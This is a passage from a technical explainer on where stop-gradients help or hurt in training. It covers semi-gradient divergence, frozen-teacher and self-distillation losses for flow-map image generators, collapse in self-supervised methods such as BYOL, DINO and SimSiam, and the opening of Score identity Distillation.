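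Training with a stop-gradient can also diverge. Suppose all rewards are zero and a model with a single parameter estimates the value of one state as $w$ and of the next as $2w$, so the correct solution is $w = 0$. If training uses only moves from the first state to the second, the residual is $w - 2w = -w$. The full gradient of half its square is $w$, so descent shrinks $w$ toward zero. The semi-gradient differentiates only the first $w$ and is therefore $-w$, so descent moves $w$ away from zero. With a step size of 0.1, fifty updates multiply $w$ by about 117.

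More generally, let the residual be $(p+q)w$, with $p$ outside the stop-gradient and $q$ inside. Descending the full gradient, $(p+q)^2w$, always shrinks $w$ if the steps are small. Descending the semi-gradient, $p(p+q)w$, enlarges $w$ whenever $q$ has the opposite sign to $p$ and a larger magnitude. Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995, in which semi-gradient learning diverges although the model can represent the correct values. He proposed using the full gradient, wholly or in part, but that would produce the wrong values in the three-state example.

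### Flow maps with a frozen teacher

Papers on flow maps usually run time from 0 for noise to 1 for a finished image. Write $b(t,x)$ for the teacher's velocity and $F(t,u,x)$ for the flow map, which takes a point $x$ at time $t$ and returns where its trajectory will be at time $u$. The student usually has the form

$$F(t,u,x) = x + (u-t)\,f(t,u,x),$$

so that a jump of length zero leaves $x$ where it is. The network $f$ then estimates the average velocity over the jump. Two equations characterise the correct map:

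$$\partial_u F = b(u, F) \quad\text{(Lagrangian)}, \qquad \partial_t F + (\partial_x F)\, b(t,x) = 0 \quad\text{(Eulerian)}.$$

In the Lagrangian equation, the destination moves with the teacher's velocity as the arrival time changes. In the Eulerian equation, it stays fixed as the starting point moves along its own trajectory. Squaring the mismatch in either equation gives a loss.

In the Lagrangian loss, the teacher evaluates the student's output. With mismatch $r = \partial_u F - b(u,F)$, the gradient of half the squared mismatch is

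$$\Big(\frac{d\,\partial_u F}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} r \;-\; \Big(\frac{dF}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} J_b(F)^\top r ,$$

and the second term is the teacher path, with the teacher's spatial Jacobian $J_b$ in it. This is the equation behind Physics Informed Distillation in another form. The Eulerian loss has no teacher path, because the student does not produce the teacher's input.

Boffi and colleagues distilled a frozen teacher with the Lagrangian loss, and their result may be a counterexample to the worry that a student will exploit gradients through its teacher. Their published algorithm takes a gradient step on the loss as written, with no stop-gradient around the teacher, although they write one explicitly into a different loss in the same paper. The student's FID on CIFAR-10 was 7.13 with two steps and 6.04 with four, compared with 5.53 for the teacher. Measured against the teacher's images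 instead of real photographs, the student's FID was only 1.27 with two steps and 1.05 with four. The Lagrangian loss fell about ten times as fast as the Eulerian loss.

If the code followed the algorithm, training achieved both a low loss and good images while gradients flowed through the teacher. But the paper does not specify how the code treated the teacher. In their later paper on training without a pretrained teacher, Boffi and colleagues describe a stop-gradient around the velocity as matching distillation from a frozen model. Freezing the teacher's weights does not stop gradients from flowing through it to the student, so they may have already treated the teacher's output as a constant in the earlier work.

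Gradients through the teacher might do less harm here than in Physics Informed Distillation, because Boffi and colleagues start each jump from a noised photograph at a random time, and many of the jumps are short. After a short jump, the student's output is still close to a noised photograph, where the teacher is accurate. The student in Physics Informed Distillation always starts from pure noise and has no real data to constrain it.

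Even in two dimensions, the student did not copy the teacher exactly. On the checkerboard data of Boffi and colleagues, the Lagrangian student matched the target distribution better than the Eulerian one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.043 against 0.079. But its average squared distance from the teacher's output for the same noise was 0.085, against 0.011 for the Eulerian student. The Lagrangian student sent some points to the edge of a different square than the teacher did. This can happen even when the residual is small, and it does little harm on a checkerboard because both destinations are valid.

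### Which wrong solutions look stationary

To see what the teacher path changes about the solutions, consider a student flexible enough to represent any curve $x(u)$ that starts at the right noise and runs until time $T$. Its loss is $\frac12\int_0^T \|r\|^2\,du$, where $r$ is the mismatch between the curve's slope and the teacher's velocity. Setting the derivative to zero for every small change of the curve gives these conditions:

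$$\text{full gradient:}\quad \frac{dr}{du} = -J_b^\top r, \quad r(T) = 0; \qquad\quad \text{stop-gradient on the teacher:}\quad \frac{dr}{du} = 0, \quad r(T)=0.$$

Each pair forces $r$ to be zero everywhere, so for an unlimited student the true trajectory is the only stationary point with or without stop-gradient. Stop-gradient does change how close a wrong curve can come to being stationary.

Rohrhofer and colleagues' networks for the equation $dy/du = y(1-y^2)$ often ended at 0 when they should have risen to 1. Near 0 the slope of the velocity is about 1, so the full gradient vanishes there when the mismatch $r$ satisfies $dr/du = -r$ and the end condition holds. The wrong curve $0.1\,e^{-u}$, which sinks to 0, has a mismatch of about $-0.2\,e^{-u}$. This satisfies the equation almost exactly and misses the end condition by only 0.00001 at $T = 10$, so the full gradient is practically zero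 even though the solution is wrong. The stop-gradient update vanishes only if $dr/du = 0$. Here $dr/du$ is about $0.2\,e^{-u}$, so descent lifts the whole curve away from 0.

This calculation explains why long time intervals made those failures more common, since the mismatch has longer to fade before the end condition applies. It also suggests that a stop-gradient would have helped, which one could check by adding one `detach()` to the experiment. Under the full-gradient condition, the mismatch fades along the curve only where the teacher's velocity pushes neighbouring points apart, and it grows where the velocity pulls them together.

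### The advice to detach the teacher

Boffi and colleagues suggest the stop-gradient for a slightly different setting, self-distillation, where one network supplies both the flow map and the velocity. The velocity is the network's average velocity for a jump of length zero, $f(u,u,x)$, and a second loss, flow matching, trains it on data. For the Lagrangian loss, they propose putting $f(u,u,F)$ inside a stop-gradient to "convexify" the objective. The stop-gradient treats the target as constant, which makes the loss quadratic in the student's prediction. Without it, the loss also depends on the prediction through a second pass of a nonlinear network.

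Dedek and Yamada applied this advice to a frozen teacher in October 2026. Feng, Karkus and colleagues (2026) go a little further in *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation*. Their student predicts a whole segment of the teacher's trajectory as a polynomial, with one output for the mean velocity and others for the curvature. The loss compares the curve's velocity with the teacher's at two random points on the predicted curve. Because the curve is a polynomial, its velocity can be calculated from a formula, without differentiating the network with respect to time.

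Feng and colleagues apply stop-gradients to both the query points and the teacher's answers, though either alone would be enough. They also detach the end of each segment before it becomes the start of the next, so gradients don't flow back through earlier evaluations of the student.

The method works on very large models. For the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 video model, blinded human raters gave it a 55.1 per cent preference share against a rival that also learns from trajectories. For the 33-billion-parameter MiniMax-H3, the share was 63.4 per cent against a student trained with Distribution Matching Distillation, and an AI judge's rating of variety rose from 1.55 to 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons test whole methods, so they do not isolate what the stop-gradients contribute.

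### A rule for stop-gradient losses

Most of these placements came from experience. Shen and colleagues offer a general rule, which they call the stopgrad regression principle. It covers losses of the form

$$\mathcal{L}[f] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(x) - \mathrm{sg}\big(T[f,y](x)\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

in which the model appears exactly once outside the stop-gradient. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is a random label from the data. The target may multiply $y$ by quantities that depend on $f$, but it may not square $y$ or use it in any other nonlinear way. Under these conditions, $f$ is stationary exactly when

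$$f(x) = T\big[f,\ \mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big](x)$$

for all inputs that training covers.

In the proof, only the first $f$ varies, so the derivative in a direction $h$ is the average of $h\cdot(f-T)$. The target is linear in $y$ apart from a constant, so averaging over the label replaces $y$ with its mean. The derivative can be zero for every $h$ only if $f - T$ is zero everywhere. The theorem also requires training inputs that cover the whole region, a continuous target and a model free to vary in every smooth direction. It identifies the stationary points but does not establish how many there are.

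Shen and colleagues also split the value of the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}[f] = \tfrac12\,\|g[f]\|^2 + V[f].$$

The first part measures how far $f$ is from a stationary point. The second, $V$, is the variance that random labels cause in the target. $V$ does not affect the semi-gradient. If $V$ is the same for every $f$ and some model makes $g$ zero, the minimum of the full loss is also stationary for the semi-gradient. If $V$ depends on $f$, following the full gradient can increase one part to reduce the other. The term $(b-c)^2/4$ in the three-state example is a variance of this kind.

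### Why MeanFlow needs its stop-gradient

MeanFlow, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a flow map directly from data without a teacher. Draw noise $x_0$ and an image $x_1$, and mix them as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. This mixture has the velocity $\dot x = x_1 - x_0$. Many pairs could have produced the same $x_t$, and the true velocity $v(t,x_t)$ is the average of $\dot x$ over all of them. Training has access only to the individual velocity, so the loss uses that:

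$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| f - \dot x - (u-t)\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\partial_t f + (\partial_x f)\,\dot x\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

This loss fits the template, with $\dot x$ as the label. The principle therefore replaces $\dot x$ by $v$, and the stationarity condition becomes the Eulerian equation with the true velocity. Any solution of that equation stays constant as the starting point moves along a trajectory. At the end of the trajectory, the jump has length zero and returns the point itself, so the true flow map is the only stationary point.

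Remove the stop-gradient, and $V$ starts to matter. For MeanFlow it is

$$V = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\partial_x F\ \mathrm{Cov}(\dot x \mid x_t)\ (\partial_x F)^{\top}\Big),$$

a penalty on how strongly the destination responds to the starting point. The full gradient reduces it by making different noise patterns lead to more similar results, just as descent on $R$ moved $b$ and $c$ together. Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is not a stationary point of the full loss, and they work out a one-dimensional Gaussian case to show that the gradient there is not zero.

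In the Gaussian case, we can also solve for the minimum of the full loss. Let noise and data both be standard normal, and consider jumps to time 1 from starting times spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true one-step map multiplies the noise by 1. The map that minimises the full loss multiplies it by $2/(2+\pi)$, or about 0.39, so the generated data have about 39% of the correct standard deviation. The minimising map has an average squared residual of 1.39, compared with 2.57 for the true map. As before, the worse map has the lower loss, and network error can't be the cause because the calculation doesn't involve a network.

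Boffi and colleagues had already pointed out this defect in the Eulerian loss with individual velocities. They noted that consistency models, a family of one-step generators, use a stop-gradient to avoid it, but warned that training may not converge to the correct solution because the stop-gradient removes the guarantee that the loss falls.

None of this applies to a frozen teacher. Once the noise and the time are fixed, the teacher's output is deterministic, so $V$ is zero and the full loss has the right minimum. Shen and colleagues stress that full gradients are sound when the loss is correctly specified. MeanFlow needs its stop-gradient because its loss uses $\dot x$ where it should use $v$. Detaching a frozen teacher has to be justified by other problems, such as nearly stationary wrong solutions, unreliable Jacobians and the compute needed to calculate them.

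### Does training reach the solution?

A unique stationary point is of little use if the update moves away from it, as in the example with $w$ and $2w$. Shen and colleagues prove convergence for MeanFlow, for an improved version of it, and for two losses of their own that they call slim. The slim losses leave a single $f$ outside the stop-gradient and put everything else inside, including the student's own derivatives. The slim Lagrangian loss, for example, is

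$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| f + (u-t)\,\mathrm{sg}(\partial_u f) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f(u,u,F)\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

If the network's velocity is already correct, following the semi-gradient for a training time $\tau$ turns the initial map $F_0$ into

$$F_\tau(t,u,x) = F^*\big(s,\,u,\ F_0(t,s,x)\big), \qquad s = t + e^{-\tau}(u-t),$$

where $F^*$ is the true flow map. The untrained map carries the point as far as the hand-off time $s$, and the true map carries it from there. As training continues, $s$ slides back towards the start and the true map takes over the whole journey. In the Eulerian losses, the true map covers the first part of the journey and the untrained map the rest. If certain derivatives are bounded, the error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\tau}$.

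By the formula, the earlier wrong curve, $0.1\,e^{-u}$ on an interval of length 10, ends at 0.000005 when $\tau = 0$. At $\tau = 1$, the hand-off occurs at time 3.68, where the curve has fallen to 0.0025. The true equation amplifies this value over the remaining 6.32 units of time, so the curve ends at 0.81. At $\tau = 2$, it ends within 0.0001 of 1. The same instability that allowed the wrong curve under the full gradient speeds up the correction here.

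The proof makes the strong assumptions that $f$ can change independently at every input, that capacity is unlimited, and that training steps are infinitely small. For the slim losses and improved MeanFlow, it also assumes that flow matching has already produced the exact velocity. Only plain MeanFlow converges without that assumption. Shen and colleagues simulated the equations on a grid, compared the results with the formula at 220 million points, and found a correlation of 1.000000. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation used a linear velocity in at most five dimensions and no neural network.

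The parameter $w$ diverged because the prediction and its target both depended on it, so every correction to the prediction moved the target twice as far. The theorem excludes such sharing by assuming independence, but a neural network shares nearly all its parameters between inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out Baird's kind of divergence in practice.

### Where the stop-gradient goes

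Shen and colleagues then compared three versions of each self-distillation loss on CIFAR-10. The first has no stop-gradient. The second uses the stop-gradient placement they credit to Boffi and colleagues, which detaches $f(u,u,F)$ in the Lagrangian loss and the product $(\partial_x F)\,f(t,t,x)$ in the Eulerian one. The third is slim. Every run lasted 200,000 training steps, and the table gives FID averaged over three random seeds for different numbers of sampling steps.

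| Loss | Stop-gradient | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | None | 291.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian | Original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian | Slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 26.9 |
| Eulerian | None | 34.3 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian | Original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| Eulerian | Slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 31.2 |

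For the Lagrangian loss, adding a stop-gradient in either place turned useless one-step images into recognisably better ones. For the Eulerian loss, the original placement made one-step FID more than three times worse than using no stop-gradient, while the slim placement improved it. Adding a stop-gradient by default is therefore not safe, since a badly placed one can hurt.

The formula with $p$ and $q$ suggests why the Eulerian placement was bad. A small ripple added to the correct flow map, varying at rate $\omega$ in time and $k$ in space, contributes $\omega$ to the residual through $\partial_t F$, which is outside the stop-gradient, and $vk$ through the spatial term, which is inside. With $v = 1$, $k = 2$ and $\omega = -1$, the full gradient shrinks the ripple at a rate of 1, and the semi-gradient makes it grow at the same rate. Finer ripples can grow faster. In the Lagrangian loss,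 the detached term contains no derivative of $F$, so it cannot outweigh the other term for fine ripples. With the slim Eulerian placement, ripples travel but do not grow.

This would also explain the large differences between seeds in the bad Eulerian runs, whose one-step FID had a standard deviation of 24.5. But the calculation is only local, and a real network cannot represent arbitrarily fine ripples. In shorter runs on ImageNet, the slim stop-gradient was again the best, but the original placement was now better than no stop-gradient. The Eulerian loss scored 128.7 with the slim placement, 195.1 with the original and 287.6 without a stop-gradient.

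The Lagrangian loss without a stop-gradient did worst on ImageNet as well. Its one-step FID worsened from about 315 after the initial flow matching to 390.8 at the end of training. The FID fell to 152.8 with the original stop-gradient placement and to 159.5 with the slim one.

The teacher in these experiments is the model itself, so removing the stop-gradient lets gradients reach the parameters by two routes, through the velocity network's input and through its weights. A frozen teacher allows only the first. The model could therefore have lowered its loss by changing the teacher's weights as well as its input, so these numbers alone don't demonstrate that a student exploits a frozen teacher.

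The results with many steps make a corrupted teacher a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. With 100 steps, the Lagrangian model without a stop-gradient reached an FID of 3.2, close to the 2.7 of the other two. Each of those steps is short and depends mainly on the model's velocity, so the velocity must have stayed largely intact and the damage was in the long jumps.

Shen and colleagues report no training losses, so we cannot use their results to distinguish exploitation from instability. Training with losses of this kind can be unstable. When Boffi and colleagues trained with the Eulerian self-distillation loss on CIFAR-10, the gradients became very large and training diverged, so they gave no FID for it.

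The slim losses save memory by keeping the student's time and space derivatives inside the stop-gradient. When either derivative is outside, backpropagation has to differentiate it and store the values needed to do so. The slim losses need less than half the memory of the versions without a stop-gradient and about two thirds as much as the original placement. Physics Informed Distillation uses the equivalent of the original Lagrangian placement, while BOOT is closer to the slim one. On CIFAR-10, the original placement gave much better images in a single step, but the difference nearly disappeared from ten steps on.

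## Self-supervised learning: collapse and its prevention

Tee and colleagues took the stop-gradient in Physics Informed Distillation from self-supervised learning, citing BYOL, DINO and MoCo v2 as precedents. In BYOL and DINO, the main danger is collapse, where the network gives the same output for every image. A frozen teacher already removes most of that danger, so the precedent is weaker than it seems.

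### Learning from two views

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. The methods discussed here make two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by cropping it at random and changing its colours. An encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, and the loss penalises disagreement between the two lists. The encoder has learned something useful if its output is unaffected by the cropping but still distinguishes a dog from a lorry. To measure this, researchers usually freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs, and report the accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes, where guessing scores 0.1 per cent.

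An encoder that returns the same output for every photograph also produces identical outputs for two views of the same photograph. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo v2 prevent this collapse by pushing apart the outputs for different photographs.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, did without these comparisons. They began with a frozen target, a network with random weights, and trained another network to predict its outputs. A linear classifier was right 1.4 per cent of the time on the random network's outputs and 18.8 per cent on the trained network's. This suggested using the improved network as the next target, and so on. Their method, BYOL, does this continuously. After every step, it moves the target's weights $\xi$ slightly towards the trained network's weights $\theta$:

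$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\,\xi + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The value of $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. The trained branch also ends in a predictor, a small network that estimates the target's output. The target branch has no predictor and receives no gradient. BYOL reached 74.3 per cent on ImageNet. In shorter runs, Grill and colleagues varied how quickly the target followed the trained network.

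| Target network | Starting value of $\tau$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random and never updated | 1 | 18.8 |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8 |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5 |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4 |
| Current copy of the trained network | 0 | 0.3 |

The frozen target was safe but taught the student little. The current copy failed even though it had a stop-gradient.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which also uses a moving average but has no predictor. Each branch outputs probabilities over a set of categories that the network learns. To keep the outputs varied, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs (centering) and makes the teacher's probabilities more extreme (sharpening). Centering stops one category from dominating but favours equal probabilities for all categories,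 and sharpening has the opposite effect. When Caron and colleagues removed either one, the student and teacher converged to constant outputs.

With both in place, DINO still needed a teacher that lagged behind the student. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 72.8 per cent when the teacher was a moving average of the student, 66.6 per cent when it was a copy of the student from the previous epoch, and 0.1 per cent when it was a copy from the previous step. All these runs blocked the gradient through the teacher.

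### The experiment with SimSiam

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average as well. In their method, SimSiam, both branches use the same encoder $f$ with the same weights, and one branch adds a predictor $h$. For views $x_1$ and $x_2$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\cos\!\big(h(f(x_1)),\,\mathrm{sg}(f(x_2))\big) \;-\; \tfrac12\cos\!\big(h(f(x_2)),\,\mathrm{sg}(f(x_1))\big),$$

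where the cosine is 1 if two outputs point in the same direction. The lowest possible loss is therefore $-1$.

Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet for 100 epochs with and without the stop-gradient and changed nothing else. Accuracy was 67.7 per cent with it and 0.1 per cent without it. They note that chance-level accuracy does not prove collapse, because a diverging run could score the same, so they also recorded the loss and the spread of the outputs. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached $-1$ and the standard deviation of the normalised outputs across images fell to zero. With it, the standard deviation stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$, the value for outputs scattered evenly in all directions, which is about 0.022 for SimSiam's $d = 2048$ output dimensions.

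These measurements establish collapse. Physics Informed Distillation lacks the equivalent evidence for exploitation.

SimSiam could also fail in other ways. With the predictor fixed at random weights, accuracy was 1.5 per cent, but the loss stayed high, so the network had not collapsed. Adding a normalisation layer to the predictor's output made training unstable, and the loss oscillated. Chen and He also removed the stop-gradient from SwAV, a method that groups images into clusters. Training diverged, whereas the same change had made SimSiam collapse.

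Even with the stop-gradient, SimSiam again scored 0.1 per cent when the predictor $h$ was removed. Without $h$, both terms of the loss contain the same cosine, with the stop-gradient on opposite sides. Each term supplies half of the gradient for one view's output, so together they give exactly half of the gradient without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient then only halves the step size, and the network collapses as before.

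### A model with two parameters

A small model shows why the predictor matters. Let each view be a single number, with $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = \mathbb{E}[x_2^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] = 0.8$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The expected loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,w^2\,(p^2 - 1.6p + 1).$$

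Collapse is $w = 0$, where the loss is zero. The full gradient with respect to $w$ is $w$ times the bracket, which equals $(p-0.8)^2 + 0.36$ and so never falls below 0.36. Gradient descent therefore shrinks $w$ towards zero whatever the predictor does.

A stop-gradient on the target, $w\,x_2$, changes the gradient with respect to $w$ to

$$p\,w\,(p - 0.8).$$

This is zero at $p = 0.8$ even if $w$ is not. The gradient with respect to $p$ is $w^2(p - 0.8)$, with or without the stop-gradient, so the predictor moves towards 0.8. While $p$ is between 0 and 0.8, $w$ grows.

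Without a predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $0.2w$ with the stop-gradient and $0.4w$ without it. As in SimSiam, the encoder still collapses with the stop-gradient, but at half the speed.

With the stop-gradient and very small steps, $w^2 - p^2$ stays constant during training. Training that starts from $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$ ends at $w \approx 0.94$ and $p = 0.8$. The loss rises from 0.106 to 0.158, while the encoder's output becomes stronger. From the same start without the stop-gradient, the loss falls to zero and the encoder becomes useless.

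Even with both a predictor and a stop-gradient, the model can collapse. From $w = 0.5$ and $p = 1.5$, the encoder weight $w$ reaches zero before the predictor weight $p$ falls to 0.8. Making the predictor's learning rate ten times the encoder's prevents this, and the same start ends at $w \approx 0.30$. Grill and colleagues saw something similar in BYOL, where raising the predictor's learning rate with the current copy as the target increased accuracy from 0.3 to 66.5 per cent.

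### Theories of why training avoids collapse

The two-parameter model is the simplest case of an analysis by Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. They studied linear encoders and predictors of any size and proved that removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor makes the encoder's weights shrink to zero. Their proof assumes that a matrix controlling the rate of shrinking stays bounded away from zero.

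The analysis also covers weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Moderate decay makes the encoder and predictor grow together, so the predictor cannot learn while the encoder learns nothing. Strong decay makes collapse unavoidable. In the two-parameter model, training can still settle at $w = p \approx 0.64$ with a decay of 0.1, but above 0.16 it can only settle at $w = 0$.

Tian and colleagues tested their theory by calculating the predictor's weights directly from the correlations between the encoder's outputs, instead of training them by gradient descent. BYOL with this predictor reached 72.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9 with a gradient-trained linear predictor and 72.5 with BYOL's standard two-layer one. The linear theory therefore captures much of what the predictor does in a real network.

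In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) dropped several of the earlier assumptions. They proved that a linear encoder always collapses when training follows the full gradient. They also confirmed the BYOL paper's conjecture that, in general, neither stop-gradient nor the moving average minimises any smooth function. Their proof uses the test that Shen and colleagues applied to flow maps. In the two-parameter model, the two cross-derivatives that would have to be equal for such a function to exist differ by $0.8w$.

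For linear networks with weight decay, Ponce and colleagues showed that the useful solutions are generally stable, so training that starts near one will converge to it, but training may start elsewhere. In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and random settings, training reached a useful solution in 92.8 per cent of trials with a moving average and in 82.0 per cent with a stop-gradient alone, and collapsed in the others. By their formula, only about half of the settings they sampled have a useful solution, so these percentages presumably exclude the settings that have none.

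In a larger experiment, Ponce and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps using the code of V-JEPA, a model that learns from unlabelled video. With both methods, the loss was lowest early on and the weights kept changing. Accuracy at recognising actions rose at first, then fell with the plain stop-gradient and levelled off with the moving average. Because neither method reached a stable end point, a theory about such points explains little about these runs.

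Other researchers have proposed different explanations for how these methods avoid collapse:

- Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two tasks, choosing a target for each image and training the encoder to match it. In support, they showed that the method still works if one computes the targets in advance for a whole epoch. They say that this does not explain why the outputs stay varied.
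- *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the effect to an extra part of the gradient that works against the component all outputs have in common.
- Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, show that the best linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection. In their account, the stop-gradient and the moving average keep the output directions distinct.
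- *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) argues that the moving average must help to prevent collapse in BYOL, because BYOL manages without the fast predictor that SimSiam needs.

### Regularisers that replace stop-gradient

One can also make collapse expensive by adding a term to the loss. In the two-parameter model, remove both the predictor and the stop-gradient and penalise the output's variance, $w^2$, for differing from 1:

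$$L = 0.2\,w^2 + \frac{\mu}{4}\,(w^2 - 1)^2 .$$

If $\mu > 0.4$, the collapsed solution is unstable and descent on the full gradient ends at $w^2 = 1 - 0.4/\mu$. With $\mu = 2$, $w$ is about 0.89. If $\mu < 0.4$, the penalty is too weak and the encoder still collapses.

Real networks need more than a penalty on variance, because outputs with the right variance can still have a degenerate shape. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use a regulariser that pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. They prove that this distribution minimises the worst-case error when one doesn't know what the outputs will be used for.

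At each training step, their regulariser draws a set of random directions, 256 in the published code, and projects the outputs onto each. If $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the projections onto one direction, the penalty is

$$N\int \Big|\,\frac1N\sum_{n} e^{i s z_n} - e^{-s^2/2}\,\Big|^2\, \omega(s)\,ds ,$$

where $\omega$ is a weight. The average inside is the characteristic function of the projected outputs, and $e^{-s^2/2}$ is that of a standard Gaussian. If all the outputs are the same, the average has size 1 at every $s$, while the Gaussian's value falls towards zero, so collapse incurs a large penalty. The gradient of the penalty stays bounded, which helps to keep training stable.

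LeJEPA has no stop-gradient and no separate teacher. It reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, and Balestriero and LeCun report a stable loss with a model of 1.8 billion parameters. In their experiments, lower training loss correlated with higher accuracy. But SimSiam without a stop-gradient reached the lowest possible loss while its accuracy was the worst possible.

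So collapse can be prevented without stop-gradient, but the results don't show that regularisers produce better networks. DINO had reached 80.1 per cent in 2021 with a smaller transformer, although it divided the images into smaller patches, which helps accuracy. Caron and colleagues also compared methods on the same network, ResNet-50, where DINO scored 75.3 per cent, BYOL 74.4, and Barlow Twins, which discourages the output numbers from duplicating one another, 73.2. Ponce and colleagues add that regularisers of this older kind had not yet succeeded at recognising actions in video.

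Ponce and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Sansone and colleagues that adds a classification task with randomly assigned labels and has theoretical guarantees against collapse. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) continues the research on LeJEPA.

Contrastive learning is further evidence that a stop-gradient matters less once the loss itself rules out collapse. When Chen and He added a stop-gradient and a predictor to SimCLR, neither helped. For the same reason, MoCo v2 is a poor precedent for Physics Informed Distillation. MoCo compares different photographs, and according to Grill and colleagues, its slowly moving network is there to keep the stored outputs for those comparisons consistent.

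### What changes when the teacher is frozen

The stop-gradient removes a different derivative in SimSiam than in Physics Informed Distillation. SimSiam's target branch uses the student's own weights, but its input is a photograph, which training cannot alter, so the stop-gradient removes the derivative with respect to the weights. In Physics Informed Distillation, the teacher's weights are fixed and its input is the student's image, so the stop-gradient removes the derivative with respect to that input.

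| | SimSiam | Physics Informed Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the target network | Shared with the student | Fixed |
| Input to the target network | A photograph | The student's image |
| Derivative that stop-gradient removes | With respect to the weights | With respect to the input |
| Wrong solution that training can reach | Constant output, with the lowest possible loss | Poor images with a small residual |
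| Reported outcome without stop-gradient | Loss of −1, no spread, 0.1% accuracy | Worse FID and distorted images |

If the target's weights and its input are both fixed, collapse is no longer a solution, and no stop-gradient is necessary. If the target in the two-parameter model is $x_2$ itself, for example, the loss becomes $\frac12(pw - 0.8)^2 + 0.18$, which is 0.5 for a collapsed encoder and 0.18 at its minimum. This is why BYOL did not collapse when its target was a frozen random network.

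When the student supplies the teacher's input, freezing the teacher's weights no longer guarantees that the student won't collapse, but in Physics Informed Distillation a constant output still produces a large residual. Suppose the data are the two points $-1$ and $+1$, and the student's trainable network returns 0 for every noise pattern. The skip connection then makes the student output $(t/80)\,z$, so its final outputs are all practically 0. Under the ideal denoiser, its average squared residual is 0.92 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $t = 0.01$. The student described earlier, which sent only 4 per cent of noise patterns to the midpoint, had an average squared residual of about 0.00006 across noise levels, so the teacher's equation penalises total collapse heavily but a few wrong images very little.

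Other losses with a frozen teacher may not give this protection. Zhao and colleagues predicted from their analysis that score distillation would collapse without an auxiliary model, even though their method already blocked gradients through the teacher.

In both SimSiam and the frozen-teacher setting, the student influences both sides of the comparison, so it can lower the loss by moving the target towards its prediction. Stop-gradient removes that option from the update. But we can't use SimSiam's fall in accuracy from 67.7 to 0.1 per cent without stop-gradient to predict how much stop-gradient will help with a frozen teacher, because SimSiam's full gradient leads to a useless solution with a perfect loss, and the full residual loss has no such solution.

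SimSiam's measurement of spread would be easy to apply to distillation by generating images from many noise patterns and calculating the standard deviation of each pixel across them. If the student trained without stop-gradient produced distorted images that varied about as much as the teacher's, that would rule out collapse to a single output. A low residual on the same images would then suggest exploitation.

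## Methods that do send gradients through a frozen network

Backpropagating through a frozen teacher can work, despite the failures described so far. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did so in *Score identity Distillation* and got the best one-step result in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. Their student reached an FID of 1.92, against 3.92 for Physics Informed Distillation and 1.97 for the teacher with 35 network evaluations. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it reached 1.52.

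SiD is a form of score distillation that uses no real images. Like several methods described earlier, it evaluates the teacher and an auxiliary network on the student's noised image, $x_t = x + t\epsilon$.

### The explicit term and the correction

SiD starts from the Fisher divergence between the student and the teacher. Write $\Delta = D_{\text{teacher}}(x_t,t) - D_{\text{aux}}(x_t,t)$ for the difference between the two denoisers. The scores differ by $\Delta/t^2$, so the obvious loss is

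$$L_{\text{explicit}} = \frac{1}{t^4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

Backpropagation through this loss gives the incomplete gradient described earlier, and Zhou and colleagues recover the missing part with an identity. An ideal auxiliary denoiser returns the average of all the student images that could lie behind $x_t$. Inside an expectation, we can therefore replace one copy of $D_{\text{aux}}$ with $x$ itself:

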